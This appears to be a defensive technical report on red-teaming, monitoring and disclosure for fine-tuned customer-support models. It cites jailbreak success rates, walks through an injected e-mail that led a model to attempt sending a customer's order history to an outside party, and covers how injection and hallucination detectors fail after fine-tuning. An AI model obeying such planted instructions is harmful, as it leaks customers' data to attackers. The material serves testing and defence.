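In their tests of 15 closed models, the most successful techniques were those they call Imposter AI (37.50%), Soft Paraphrase (29.21%) and System Prompts (27.69%). The prompts mix jailbreaks with direct prompt injection, and the leading types of content were hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. The firm would have to replace these prompts with the attacks that work best on its own model, such as false claims about refund policy or requests for another customer's orders.

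Conley and Chang set the limit at three points because the 95% margin of error on each model's overall rate was at most 2.11 points. But that margin applies to all 2,006 single prompts per model. A technique that accounted for 200 of them and succeeded 30% of the time would have a margin of about 6.4 points, so a three-point rise could easily be chance. Reusing the same prompts removes some of this noise, and running the old model twice shows how much remains. The rule only delays a release until someone has looked into the rise, so the firm can accept some false holds, and the review can use more prompts.

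The rule can also fail to flag serious harm. An attack that succeeded 0.5% of the time could become six times as successful without crossing the limit. A model that got two points worse with every release would be ten points worse after five, without triggering a review. The firm should therefore compare each release with the parent model as well as with the version in use. It should also hold any release in which an attack makes the model send customer data to a stranger, however rarely. Conley and Chang's rule covers only attacks, so the firm needs a separate limit for unsupported answers.

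The tests should also include attacks that span several messages. Conley and Chang tested GPT-5.4 and found that single prompts succeeded 2.74% of the time, while attacks that could adapt succeeded 24.68% of the time. They recommend a manual review if the two rates differ by more than 15 percentage points.

Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells security products. One of these products, AI Defense, tests models and generates protective filters for them, according to its data sheet. Cisco's blog post about the report says that the findings inform such products, so the company has an interest in persuading customers that models need outside protection. A firm can use the three-point rule without buying anything, and can check the statistics behind it for itself.

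### Checking live answers for hallucinations

When a support model answers from manuals, the firm can check its replies against them. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) use a second model, the *observer*, which reads the source passages, the question and the finished answer but writes nothing. They average the observer's activations at one of the middle layers over the answer's tokens, and a linear probe turns the average into a probability that the answer contains something unsupported. They trained the probe on 15,090 answers that people had checked against their sources.

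The researchers measured performance by *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen unsupported answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen supported one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The probe scored 0.879–0.894 with four observers, and 0.924 when combined with LettuceDetect, a program that marks unsupported passages. Prompting the same observers to judge whether an answer was supported gave only 0.418–0.728, although the researchers tried just one prompt and didn't tune it. Reading an answer took 60 to 198 milliseconds, depending on the observer, so the firm could check every reply before sending it.

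This design suits derivatives because the firm can replace its adapter without changing the observer. The test answers came from six models, and leaving one out of the probe's training lowered its AUC by at most about 0.02. But all six models date from 2023, and all the answers were in English.

The probe's alarms become less reliable as hallucinations become rarer. About 10% of the answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo contained something unsupported, compared with 35% overall. On those two models, the probe's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, was only about 0.40 at the standard threshold. If the firm reduces hallucination, it will also have to reset its detector's threshold.

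Some replies have no source to check, and for these the firm can ask the model the same question several times. If the answers disagree, the model is probably guessing. *Semantic entropy*, which Farquhar and colleagues described in 2024, measures disagreement in meaning instead of wording. A program puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, and then calculates

H = −Σ *p*(*c*) · ln *p*(*c*)

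where *p*(*c*) is the share of answers in group *c* and the sum runs over all the groups. (A more elaborate version weights each answer by the probability that the model gave it.) Suppose the firm asks ten times how long a warranty lasts. If seven answers say two years, two say one year and one says five, the entropy is about 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and about 2.30 if they were all different.

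According to Rathmayr and colleagues, checking entropy takes five to ten times as much computation as generating one answer, so the firm might reserve it for replies about safety or money. It also can't catch a mistake the model makes every time. If the model learned a wrong part number from the tickets or a common misconception in pretraining, all ten answers could agree and the entropy would be zero.

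Employees need to read a sample of replies, including some chosen at random from those no detector flagged, because otherwise the firm can't estimate how many hallucinations the detector misses. Suppose the model sends 10,000 replies in a month, the detector flags 500, and employees find hallucinations in 100 of those. They also read 300 of the other 9,500 at random and find three more. At that rate, the detector missed about 95 hallucinations and caught about half of the total. The estimate is rough, because three cases in 300 are compatible with anything from about 20 to 275 missed hallucinations.

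### Detecting injections in live traffic

The most direct way to detect injections is to run a classifier on each incoming message. Chen and colleagues trained a small classifier on their pairs of web pages with and without an injection. On HTML pages, it caught about 98% of the injections and flagged 1.35% of the clean pages. GPT-6 Astra, which they only prompted to act as a detector, caught about 97% but flagged 14.32% of the clean pages. The comparison favours their classifier because they trained it on other pages from the same collection. Several of the researchers work for Perplexity, which makes a browser agent.

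The classifier's false-positive rate rose to 7.40% on the same pages converted to Markdown, a simpler text format. Customers' e-mails often arrive as HTML too, and the firm's program may convert them before the model reads them. The firm should run the classifier on the version that the model reads and measure the classifier's error rates on that version.

Classifiers also tend to miss attacks unlike those in their training data. *PromptSleuth* (2025) describes a fine-tuned classifier that had an F1 of 0.985 on known kinds of attack but performed significantly worse on new ones. When a new attack appears, the firm should test it on both the detector and the support model.

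Other detectors watch the model instead of the message. Attention Tracker, which Hung and colleagues introduced in 2025, follows a selection of attention heads as the model prepares to answer. For each head it calculates

focus = attention to the instruction / (attention to the instruction + attention to the data)

and it raises an alarm if the average falls below a threshold, since a successful injection should draw attention away from the real instruction. *BASIS* (2026) reports a perfect AUC of 1.000 for this method on six models. But Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, found that on AgentDojo it did little better than chance for most model families. They attribute this to the long, structured tool outputs that an agent reads. Their AgentDojo sample had only 51 cases, but a support model also reads order records and long e-mail threads,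 so the firm shouldn't rely on a score from short texts.

A detector can also look at what the model tries to do. Kawasaki and Lee describe MELON, a 2025 method that runs each step of an agent's work a second time with the user's request hidden. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a web page and the agent tries to make a payment. If the agent tries to make the same payment with the request hidden, the page probably prompted it, and MELON flags it. The second run doubles the computation.

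MELON and Attention Tracker both require the user's request to be separate from the untrusted text, but a customer's e-mail combines the two. The firm can instead raise an alarm whenever the model attempts a tool call that the access rules forbid, such as a request for another customer's orders. Legitimate messages should rarely cause such a call, although the model could make one by hallucinating an account number.

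### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 contain an injection. Its detector flags 95% of injections and 1% of clean requests.

real alarms = 0.95 × 100 = 95

false alarms = 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

Staff would get 10,094 alarms a day, fewer than one in a hundred of them real, and five injections would still go undetected. For half the alarms to be real at the same recall, the service would have to cut its false-positive rate from 1% to about 0.0095%.

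Published scores can hide this problem because many test sets contain as many attacks as clean inputs. Half of the pages in Chen and colleagues' test contain an injection, and GPT-6 Astra had a respectable F1 of 0.92 on the HTML versions. But at the same false-positive rate, the model would raise about 143,000 false alarms a day at the large service.

Chen and colleagues encountered this problem when they collected their data. A classifier and a list of suspicious text patterns flagged about 1.09 million distinct pages from a browser agent's traffic. Three models then judged each page twice, and only 5.3% of the pages got the four out of six votes needed to count as an injection.

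The appliance firm has the same problem on a smaller scale. If it received 10,000 messages a month, with the same share of attacks and the same detector, it could expect one injection and about 100 false alarms, few enough for an employee to read every flagged message. The large service would need a second condition, such as stopping a flagged request only if the model also tries to use a sensitive tool. If 2% of the falsely flagged requests met that condition, about 200 false alarms a day would remain. The service would no longer stop injections that only spoil an answer, but its staff could focus on those that could do more harm.

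### Whether a detector survives fine-tuning

A classifier that reads only text works the same way after the firm changes its model, but a probe that reads the support model's internal activity may not. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two instruction-tuned models and applied them unchanged to quantised and fine-tuned versions. The probes were meant to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that the model should refuse.

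| Change to the model | Cases in which AUC fell by at least 0.05 | Cases in which AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (three kinds) | 0.8–3.3% | 0% |
| LoRA adapter, kept separate | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA adapter, merged | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| Adapter trained on a quantised model (QLoRA) | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Fine-tuning therefore degraded the probes' performance much more than quantisation did, even though quantisation can change individual weights more. Duan did not test the firm's sequence of merging an adapter and then quantising the result.

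A small fall in AUC can hide a larger fall in recall. Across all the changes, the harmful-request probe's AUC fell by a median of only 0.024, but its recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points. New probes trained on the changed models recovered most of the loss, which suggests that fine-tuning had moved the information inside the model without erasing it. Duan reports a follow-up test in which realigning the model's activity with the parent's repaired all 111 cases that needed repair, without new labelled examples.

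Tsatsos (2026) found more encouraging results in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. He trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them to distilled and instruction-tuned versions of those models. The change in AUC ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. The threshold transferred less well, as the probes flagged 29–42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous on the base models and 38–68% on the distilled models.

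The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Tsatsos trained his probes on XSTest, a set of prompts that Duan used for the refusal probe. The refusal probe was Duan's most stable, with a fall of at least 0.05 in only 8% of cases, compared with 57% for the personal-information probe. Whether a probe survives fine-tuning seems to depend heavily on what it detects.

Neither study tested probes for hallucination or prompt injection. *PIShield* (2025) found layers where injection probes worked well in every instruction-tuned model it tested, but none in the version of Llama-3.1-8B without instruction tuning. If the signal these probes detect comes from learning to follow instructions, further training on support tickets could alter it and make the probes less reliable.

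Hallucination probes can often detect hallucinations in another model's answers. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), the AUC of a probe on a Mistral model differed by at most 0.02 depending on whether it was trained on that model's answers or Llama's. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) found that detectors generally did best on their own model's answers, but that the size of the detecting model mattered more. In *HACK* (2025), however, a probe caught a model's hallucinations better after training on examples specific to that model. These experiments changed the source of the answers but not the weights of the model reading them. They therefore give more support for using an unchanged model to read a derivative's answers than for moving a probe from a parent model to its derivative.

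New subject matter may be a greater problem for detectors than a new model. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that performance dropped substantially on new datasets, even for similar tasks. The firm should therefore keep a set of labelled messages and replies from its own mailbox and run every detector on that set after each release and whenever the firm starts selling a new kind of product. It should compare recall at a fixed false-positive rate, then set a new threshold if necessary.

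### What a log must record

When a customer reports a bad reply, the firm needs to reproduce it. Each reply in the log should carry a release number that leads to a fixed record of the following:

- the lineage record that the firm kept when it made the model, including the adapter's version and the hashes of the model file, its parent and its base model
- the versions of the chat template, system prompt, tools and detectors
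- the version of the test set that the release passed, with its results.

The log also needs details that vary between messages, such as the full input, the sampling settings, the detectors' scores and every tool call the model attempted. To help trace injections, *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests recording the identity, source and hash of each retrieved document, which can reveal that the same document keeps turning up before the model misbehaves. It also suggests checking that tool outputs have the expected form, since a sentence in a field meant for "true" or "false" may be an instruction. This position paper doesn't measure how many attacks such a log would reveal.

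With these records, the firm can run the same input through each model in the lineage.

| Result | Likely source of the failure |
|---|---|
| The parent also fails | The parent, unless unrelated models fail too |
| The parent passes, but the merged model fails | The adapter |
| The merged model passes, but the 4-bit model fails | Quantisation |
| The 4-bit model fails only with a certain template, document or tool output | The application |

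One run of each model isn't enough if the application chooses tokens partly at random. A failure that occurs 5% of the time has about a 36% chance of not appearing in 20 runs, and it takes about 60 runs to bring that chance down to 5%. The firm can also check whether the version of the test set used for the model contained a similar item. If it did, the firm can look up whether the model passed it or someone accepted the failure. If it didn't, the firm should add one.

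### The privacy cost of logging

A complete log of a support mailbox contains names, addresses and order histories, so it gives the attackers the firm is trying to detect a new target. European data-protection law also requires organisations to keep only the personal data they need, and only for as long as they need it. The firm could keep release records indefinitely, since they needn't contain customer data, but delete the full text of ordinary messages after a few weeks. It could keep messages from suspected incidents for longer, with access limited to the people investigating them.

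If the firm replaces the text with a hash, it can still tell whether two messages are identical, but it can't run them through a model. Hashes also don't reliably hide short items such as phone numbers, because anyone can hash every possible number and look for a match. Using a secret key in the hash prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

If the firm wants to keep failures as test items, it could remove private information from them the way Chen and colleagues did with real web pages that contained injections. They masked personal details automatically, then had a model replace names, contact details and brands with invented ones while leaving the injection unchanged. Another model checked the result, and people inspected about a tenth of the pages. They discarded any page that still failed the checks after three rounds of rewriting. The firm should run the rewritten message through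 its model before deleting the original, because the rewriting may have changed a detail that the failure depended on.

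## Warning the makers and users of derivative models

Suppose the appliance firm finds an e-mail in its log falsely claiming that company policy requires the assistant to copy a customer's order history to an outside auditor. The model attempted the transfer, but the firm's access rules stopped it. The firm then runs the e-mail 200 times on its base model, which attempts the transfer 60 times. An unrelated model of similar ability does so four times in 200 runs. The weakness probably comes from the base model, so many of its other derivatives may share it, and some of their makers will have set looser access rules than the firm's.

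To protect those other users, the firm's warning has to reach the base model's maker, the site that hosts the model, the makers of other derivatives, and the companies that use them (the *deployers*). Some systems for passing on warnings already exist at each step, but nearly all were built for ordinary software.

### Telling the base model's maker

The firm should report the failure to the maker of the earliest model in the lineage that shows it. If the firm's parent model were itself a derivative, and the base model resisted the e-mail, the base model's maker could do little about the failure.

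Finding the right form for reporting a flaw can be hard. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 channels for reporting flaws in AI systems. Those run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI accept reports only about the company's own systems, while coordinating bodies and incident databases cover systems from any maker. The forms have between 7 and 53 fields, and only three of the 12 channels accept anonymous reports. Most ask for little more than the model's name, or leave the rest to free text. If a weakness might affect derivatives, the maker also needs the hash of the model file, the chat template, the sampling settings, and the number of successes and attempts on the base model and the control.

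Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the flaw reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when competing models could plausibly have the same flaw. They built a reporting tool, FLARE-AI, to get around this. It has six required questions and produces a machine-readable report, which the reporter can send to several developers, security agencies and databases at once. They developed it with 49 experts from 32 organisations but haven't yet measured whether it gets more reports to the right people. They also leave the problem of flaws that spread through fine-tuning to future work, so the makers of derivative models would still depend on someone else to pass the warning on.

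### Whether the weakness can have an identifier

Software companies identify a known security flaw by its number in a public catalogue, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. Authorised organisations, many of them software makers, assign the numbers. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, forbid these organisations to accept or reject a flaw solely because it involves AI. The definition of a vulnerability includes behaviour that lets someone violate a security policy, which could cover an e-mail that extracts another customer's orders. The definition would not cover an invented part number, because a vulnerability must have a security impact.

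Even the e-mail may not count as a vulnerability. Under the same rules, a way to bypass an "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation technique is normally not a vulnerability, and an assigner could put a model's trained resistance to injection in that category. An assigner may, however, treat planted backdoors as vulnerabilities.

In practice, the list includes prompt-injection flaws in applications. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* gives the official description of this type of weakness, which places the fault in how a product builds its prompts. CVE-2024-3303, for example, let an attacker use prompt injection to read private issues in GitLab, a platform for software projects. The record lists the versions in which GitLab fixed it, so an administrator only has to check a version number. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists 29 records of this type,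 including one from November 2026 for an application whose chat assistant could be made to reveal its hidden instructions.

Model makers have resisted extending the CVE list to models' behaviour. OpenAI (2025) assigns CVE numbers for its own products but excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses, which it asks people to report through other channels. According to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025), a working group drafting guidance on AI flaws also emphasised that most problems arise in applications rather than in models.

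NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the fullest argument for this position. When an attacker extracts data from a database through a badly written website, the website is at fault, because the database worked as designed. NVIDIA argues that a model that follows a hostile prompt is also working as designed, and that the application should have controlled access to the model. A CVE number for a model would be useful only if the problem were specific to that model, but every model is open to these kinds of attack. NVIDIA allows a possible exception for deliberately backdoored weights.

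NVIDIA publishes models itself, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The argument is right about where the best remedy often is, as the firm's access rules show. But a paired test can show that an attack is specific to one family. If an attack succeeds 30% of the time on one base model and 2% on a comparable one, a buyer learns something about the first model that they wouldn't learn from a general warning about injection.

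GitHub's security advisories have a similar gap. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) collected 295 advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026 that mentioned language-model components. In a random sample of 100, 18% involved prompt injection. The advisories identify a software package, its affected versions and the type of coding error, but have no field to show that a model was involved, so the researchers had to sort the 133 affected packages by hand. One advisory correctly records a code-injection flaw in the spacy-llm package but does not say that an attacker could reach the flaw through prompts and the model's output. GitHub's advisories therefore cover injection, but as a defect in the software around a model.

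### Why a software advisory fits poorly

A software advisory usually concerns a fault in particular lines of code, which are either present or absent. The firm's weakness is measured as a rate, which depends on the wording of the attack, the template and the sampling settings. If the base model's maker released a new version that attempted the transfer in 3 of 200 trials instead of 60, the measured rate would be 1.5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.3% to 4.3%. If the true rate is 1.5%, an attacker who sends 100 such e-mails still has about a 78% chance of at least one success. Calling this version "fixed" in an advisory would therefore mislead readers, but the label "affected" would hide a large improvement.

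The rules for shared flaws are also hard to apply to a model family. Products that contain the same vulnerable code share one CVE number, but if the assigner isn't sure whether the code is shared, each product should get its own number. A quantised copy and a fully fine-tuned model both descend from the base weights, but few of their weights may be identical to the originals, so an assigner might reasonably issue one number for the whole family or hundreds.

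The largest difference between software libraries and base models is in how a flaw is fixed. A firm whose program uses a faulty library can often install the corrected version and keep the program running. A derivative model contains its own altered copy of the base model's weights, so a new base model doesn't change it, and the firm would have to make the derivative again. The base model's maker could instead publish the difference between its old and new weights for others to add to their derivatives, as in model merging. But this might not remove the weakness, and a firm that had kept only the 4-bit file of its derivative would have no suitable weights to add the difference to.

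A better record for a behavioural weakness would give:

- the hash of each model tested, with its template and settings
- the number of successes and attempts for each model, including unrelated controls
- the derivatives tested so far, with every other known derivative marked as untested
- any safeguard that works without changing the weights.

CVE records already allow a product's status to be "unknown" when it might be affected. This is the right default for a derivative model, because it is likely enough to have inherited the weakness to justify a test, but its status is uncertain until then.

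### What the model host passes on

Hosts do attach warnings to models, but for dangers other than hallucination and prompt injection. The security company Protect AI scans models on Hugging Face and publishes the results. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, tracked 16,977 models that Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. They found 3,757 of these models (22.1%) named in public code on GitHub, in 21,313 places across 5,040 repositories. They also found 419 fine-tuned derivatives made from 136 of the flagged models.

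These flags cover files that can run hidden code when a program opens them, backdoors built into a network, and unsafe operations that start when the model runs. They don't cover hallucination or susceptibility to prompt injection, and there seems to be no comparable public flag for either. The researchers looked most closely at 289 of the flagged models, examining how programs loaded them, and none of those had a backdoor flag.

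The study also can't show how often a danger passes from parent to derivative. Of the 419 derivatives, 43 were flagged themselves, but many of the others may never have been scanned. One hundred of the 419 came from YOLO11, which is an image model, not a language model. Unsafe files spread differently from unsafe behaviour. A maker can remove the danger of hidden code by saving the weights in a safer format, as the makers of four of the 24 derivatives of one sentiment classifier had done, but this wouldn't fix a weakness to prompt injection.

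A model's name in a program's code doesn't prove that anyone runs the model. The most referenced model was a tiny one that Hugging Face provides for automated software tests. Even so, the study shows that a warning on a model's page often doesn't reach the model's users or doesn't deter them. Nguyen and colleagues recommend showing the warning when a program requests the download. They also propose adding machine-readable vulnerability records to accompany AI bills of materials, so that software can pass a warning down a chain of derivatives.

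A host could use the same route for behavioural weaknesses. It knows which account uploaded each model, and it can find a model's derivatives through the parents that uploaders declare. But fewer than a third of Hugging Face models declare a parent, and the host can't see derivatives that companies keep private, such as the appliance firm's.

Subscriptions would reach some makers and users of derivative models. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes a disclosure centre that tags each report and sends it to the tag's subscribers. Its example is Meta subscribing to the tag "Llama 3.3", but a company that had fine-tuned Llama 3.3 could also subscribe, without telling anyone what it had made. The company would still need to know which models its own was derived from.

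### Warning people without arming attackers

If the firm published its e-mail, an attacker could try it on every derivative of the base model the same day. Software researchers usually avoid this by keeping a flaw secret until the maker has a fix. OpenAI, for instance, asks people who report a vulnerability not to publicise it while the company works on a fix. For a model family, publishing at that point is too early, because all the existing derivatives are still exposed when the base model's maker releases its new version, and their makers may be hearing of the problem for the first time.

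*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) describes a more cautious way to disclose failures found in several language models. The public version includes the test procedure, the scoring rules and edited prompts. Full transcripts go only to the affected providers and, in confidence, to peer reviewers. This works well if there are a few large providers. But if a base model has hundreds of derivatives, the restricted group becomes so large that someone will probably leak the attack, and anyone could join it by uploading a derivative.

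The host could solve part of this by running the attack itself. It would test the public derivatives and send each maker the attack's success rate, a general description of the weakness and advice on access rules, but not the text of the attack. Private derivatives are harder to test, because sending the attack to a company's model reveals it to anyone who can read the company's logs. The host could instead send their makers a milder message that tests the same weakness with a harmless goal, such as adding a certain word to the reply. Passing that test would be weaker evidence of resistance than withstanding the real attack.

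Reports of most hallucinations need less secrecy, since knowing that a model misstates a warranty period is little help to an attacker. Invented names of software packages are an exception. If someone published a list of these names, an attacker could register them, fill the packages with malicious code and wait for the model to recommend them.

### Reaching the companies that use derivatives

A company may not know that it uses a derivative of the affected model, especially if its supplier calls the model "our own". Ordinary software has a similar problem. At a forum held by the CVE Program (2026) in July, Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat, a software company, described the difficulty of linking a flaw in one component to all the products that contain it. Names are inconsistent and identifiers incomplete, so customers get false alarms. AI tools are also finding a growing number of software flaws,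 the subject of the forum, and this has already increased the workload of the people who process CVE records. Adding thousands of derivative models to the same system would increase that workload further and make it harder to identify the affected products.

The CVE rules direct most notifications towards the source of a flaw. A software maker that assigns CVE numbers must notify another such company if it finds a flaw in that company's component, but it does not have to find everyone who built on the component. The rules also discourage assigning numbers to flaws in products that were never publicly available, which include most models that companies fine-tune for their own use.

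A contract can fill this gap for a purchased model. The buyer can require its supplier to name the base model, pass on any warning about it within a fixed number of days, and report the result of a new paired test. Until that result arrives, the buyer can remove the model's access to the relevant tool or have employees approve each use of it.

### What it would cost to test the descendants

A host might prefer to find inherited weaknesses before anyone reports them. That could mean using a test of 5,000 prompts to check a collection of 161 base models with 98,436 descendants, about 611 per base model.

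| Models tested | Prompts for each | Total calls |
|---|---|---|
| 161 base models | 5,000 | 805,000 |
| All 98,436 descendants | 5,000 | 492,180,000 |

Testing every descendant takes about 611 times as many calls as testing the base models. But testing only the base models would miss new failures and wouldn't show which old ones fine-tuning had repaired. The host can get much of this information from shorter tests on a sample of descendants.

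The host can use a shorter test because it already has the base model's results. Suppose the base model fails 1,000 of the 5,000 prompts. For each descendant, the host randomly selects 400 of those failures and 600 of the 4,000 prompts that the base model passed. From the 400, it can estimate the carry-over rate to within about five percentage points. From the 600, it can estimate a new-failure rate near 10% to within about two and a half points. The sample contains a larger share of base-model failures than the full test, so the host must weight the two rates by 20% and 80%, the base model's shares of failures and passes, to estimate the descendant's overall failure rate.

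The host then selects the 1,000 most used descendants for testing, because a failure in one of those affects the most people. It also draws 60 at random from the remaining models of each of five types: full fine-tunes, adapters, merges, quantised models and distilled models. If one in 20 models of a type has a serious new weakness, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one, since 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046.

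| Part of the scheme | Models | Prompts for each | Total calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models, full test | 161 | 5,000 | 805,000 |
| Most-used descendants, short test | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Random sample by type, short test | 300 | 1,000 | 300,000 |
| **Total** | **1,461** | | **2,105,000** |

The total is about 0.4% of the calls needed to test everything. If, for example, the sampled merges had many more new failures than the other types, the host would sample more merges and look for a common cause.

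The scheme would often miss weaknesses that are rare within a type. If only one merged model in 100 had a particular fault, a sample of 60 would include no faulty models about 55% of the time. The random part also averages fewer than two descendants per family, so it could easily miss a problem that arises only when people quantise one base model. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, since automated tests can inflate them and a model with few downloads may run in a hospital. The scheme also excludes private derivatives and those with no declared parent. A fixed set of prompts would underestimate the danger from attackers who adapt.

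The host can test every descendant for a single reported weakness instead of taking a sample. Running the firm's e-mail 200 times on each of 611 descendants would take about 122,000 calls, less than a sixth as many as the full test of the base models. Much of the work would be getting so many models to run. If each were a 16-gigabyte file, the host would have to load nearly ten terabytes of weights. Adapters would require less loading, because the host could load the base model once and swap them in and out.

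### When a modifier becomes a provider in European law

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, and someone who fine-tunes such a model might become the provider of a new one. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) and its *General FAQ*, a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the computation used to train the original model.

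Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that the Commission uses the threshold to judge whether the modification has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and assumes that it has if the computation exceeds one-third. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the threshold is an "indicative criterion" and applies only to downstream modifiers, not to the original provider.

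A common rule of thumb estimates training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), as

6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Full fine-tuning doesn't change the number of weights, so how much computation it takes compared with the original training depends on the number of tokens. Training an adapter takes somewhat less. Suppose the firm's base model has 8 billion weights and its maker trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which would have taken about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. In fine-tuning, the firm goes through 100,000 tickets of 500 tokens each three times, or 150 million tokens.

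| Change to the base model | Training tokens | FLOP (at most) | Share of original | Modifier becomes provider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, or merging without training | 0 | No training | 0% | No |
| The firm's adapter | 150 million | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | No |
| Further pretraining on specialist text | 100 billion | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 0.7% | No |
| Very large further pretraining | 6 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 40% | Yes |

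To cross the threshold, the firm would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens, over 30,000 times as many as its tickets contain. Almost any fine-tuning that an ordinary company can afford falls below it.

Freshfields explains that if the modifier neither knows nor can estimate the original computation, the threshold becomes one-third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and one-third of 10²³ for others. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* presents these fallback figures as if they were the general threshold, and the difference can matter. Training the firm's base model on another 2 trillion tokens would take about 9.6 × 10²² FLOP, which is only 13% of the original computation but almost three times the 3.3 × 10²² fallback.

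According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a modifier who becomes a provider needs to cover only the modification in the documentation, the summary of training data and the copyright policy. If the original model poses systemic risk, however, the modifier must meet all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* points out that the modifier and the original provider may both have to comply.

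The amount of computation used in fine-tuning is a poor measure of how far a model's resistance to attack has changed. ElZemity and colleagues needed only about 55,000 training examples to raise Mistral 7B's injection failures sharply. Even if each example had 1,000 tokens, their three passes through the data would have taken about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, nearly 5,000 times less than the fallback threshold. A company that fine-tuned its own model in the same way would have none of a provider's duties for the modification.

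The Commission's reason for a high threshold is that many European businesses modify existing models, and those that make only small changes shouldn't carry all the obligations of a provider, as a spokesperson told The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. This is a good reason to exempt the appliance firm from providing copyright policies and training summaries, but a weaker reason to exempt it from a short comparison with the parent model before it connects the new model to customers' data.

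A firm that falls below the threshold is not the provider of a general-purpose model, but it remains responsible for its customers' personal data under data-protection law. The AI Act also has incident-reporting rules, which Longpre and colleagues describe as covering high-risk systems. A mailbox that answers questions about dishwashers probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

### Who should have to do what

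One argument for placing duties on base-model makers is cost, since one full test of a base model can warn the makers of hundreds of derivatives. The base model's maker also knows most about how it was trained and can release a better version. Makers can reply that they don't control what others do with published weights and can't recall them, and that new failures in derivatives aren't their doing. Heavy liability might also lead them to stop publishing weights. These are strong objections to making them answer for every derivative, but much weaker objections to requiring them to accept reports, publish known failure rates and warn the host, because none of these duties requires control over anyone else's model.

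People could also dispute what counts as a flaw in a base model. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), which proposed a reporting process for AI modelled on the one for software, defined a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of a model's design. A base model's maker could say it never designed the model to read strangers' e-mails. The firm did design its derivative for that, so the same behaviour could be a flaw in the derivative but not in the base model. A duty to publish measured rates would avoid this dispute because it would apply whether or not anyone called the result a flaw.

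Hosts can reach more derivatives than anyone else, and can warn people at the moment of download. The main objection is that they would be judging models whose uses they don't know, from incomplete lineage labels. A false flag could ruin the reputation of a small maker's model, and a missing flag could give users false confidence. A host can avoid most of these problems by reporting facts instead of verdicts. For example, it can write "The parent failed this test and nobody has tested this model," which is accurate even if the derivative turns out to be safe. The host should also let a maker add its own test results and dispute a wrong parent label.

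Makers of derivatives are the only ones who can say what their fine-tuning changed, and they already have both models. But many are hobbyists, and most of their models have hardly any users, so requiring everyone to test would create a lot of paperwork for little protection. It would be more proportionate to ask every maker to name the parent model, and to require a paired test only from those who sell a model or whose model reaches a certain level of use.

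Deployers decide whether a model can send e-mail or issue refunds, so they have the most control over how much damage a weakness can do. They can also act immediately, whereas a new base model may take months. But a small shop can't audit the model it rents, and if every deployer had to find inherited weaknesses alone, thousands would repeat the same tests. Their duties should therefore focus on what they control: limiting the model's access, keeping a contact for warnings, and reporting failures they discover. The appliance firm's access rules blocked the e-mail, but the firm should still report the attack, because the next company to receive that e-mail may have no such rules.
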